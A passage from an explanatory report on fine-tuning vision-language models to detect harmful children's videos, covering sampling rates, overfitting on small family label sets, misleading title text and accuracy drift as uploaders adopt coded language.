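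Zhou and colleagues combined the two remedies. They ran their fine-tuned model on the first ten seconds of each video at four sampling rates, from 0.3 to 1 frame a second, and flagged the video if any of the four runs did. This caught 169 of the 175 harmful test videos, compared with 160 for a single run, but it also wrongly flagged 14 harmless videos instead of 8 and took almost five times as long. Some of the gain may have come from running the model four times rather than from varying the sampling rate. The researchers did not check this by comparing the method with four runs on the same frames.

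Their test provides little evidence about brief scenes late in a video. The model was 93.4% accurate using only the first ten seconds and 94.3% accurate using frames from the whole video, so the harm must usually have been apparent early. The first ten seconds of Pip's cartoon might contain only some counting and a kitten opening a drawer, so a classifier limited to them could miss a harmful scene later.

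When the frames contain the evidence, training could in principle teach a model to use it better. But no published study appears to have measured how fine-tuning affects the classification of quickly cut children's videos. The general accuracy gains above don't show whether it helps with these videos, because none of the studies reports results separately for fast and slow editing.

The evidence on crowded pictures is also indirect. *MaLoRA* (2025) tested models on still pictures with irrelevant text in the prompt. After ordinary LoRA training, the text easily misled the models into mistakes such as miscounting objects. An adapter designed to treat text and pictures differently made a model much better at ignoring the text. An operator who fine-tunes in the usual way therefore shouldn't assume the model will stop trusting a title like "Learn Numbers with Pip!".

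### One family's labels

A family could label its own videos and train an adapter to match its standard. YouthCare's preference lists need no training, so a parent can change them at any time. An adapter, however, might learn distinctions that the family finds hard to put into words. No published study appears to have trained an adapter on a family's video labels.

The main risk is overfitting, where the model learns accidental features of the training examples. There might be 10,000 irrelevant features, such as red curtains or a particular jingle, that each appear at random in half of all videos. With ten labelled videos, each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels perfectly, so about ten will do so by luck. With 20 videos, probably none will. Real models can combine features, so they need many more examples than this calculation suggests.

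*General Hazard Detection* presents LoRA as a way to train on limited data without overfitting. *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models* (2025) used LoRA to teach a model to distinguish two types of galaxy, but training went badly with very few labels, partly because of overfitting. The fine-tuned model was also highly sensitive to differences between the training and test prompts. If the same happens with a family's classifier, a parent who rewrites a rule after training may get worse results. The operator would then lose one of the main benefits of using a language model, the ability to change a rule by rewriting the prompt.

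A family would also struggle to tell whether its adapter worked. If it tested the classifier on 20 labelled videos it had kept out of training and the classifier got 18 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Pooling the labels of families with similar standards would help, although it would make the classifier less personal.

### When trends change

A fine-tuned classifier can become outdated as uploaders adopt new jokes, slang and disguises. Zhou and colleagues report that 11% of the harmful videos they found used coded language to avoid detection, and a classifier may miss code words that came into use after it was trained.

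MTikGuard hints at how large the effect could be. The researchers checked each version of the system on a validation set, the videos used to choose the best version before the final test. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.8% when they added 119 newer videos to the 396 already in that set and retrained the system. If accuracy on the older videos stayed the same, the system classified only about 65 of the newer ones (55%) correctly, even though its training data now included 656 videos from the same new collection.

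Age may not be the only cause. The newer videos came from trending hashtags, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall to ambiguous cases and an uneven mix of labels. The final test contained only older videos, so its score of about 88% would not have revealed the problem.

The obvious response is to update the model regularly, as KuaiMod does, but Lu and colleagues do not compare the updated model with an unchanged one, so the benefit of daily training is unknown. Young children rarely report videos, so a service for them would get few new cases from viewer reports. It would need people to label fresh random samples of videos at regular intervals.
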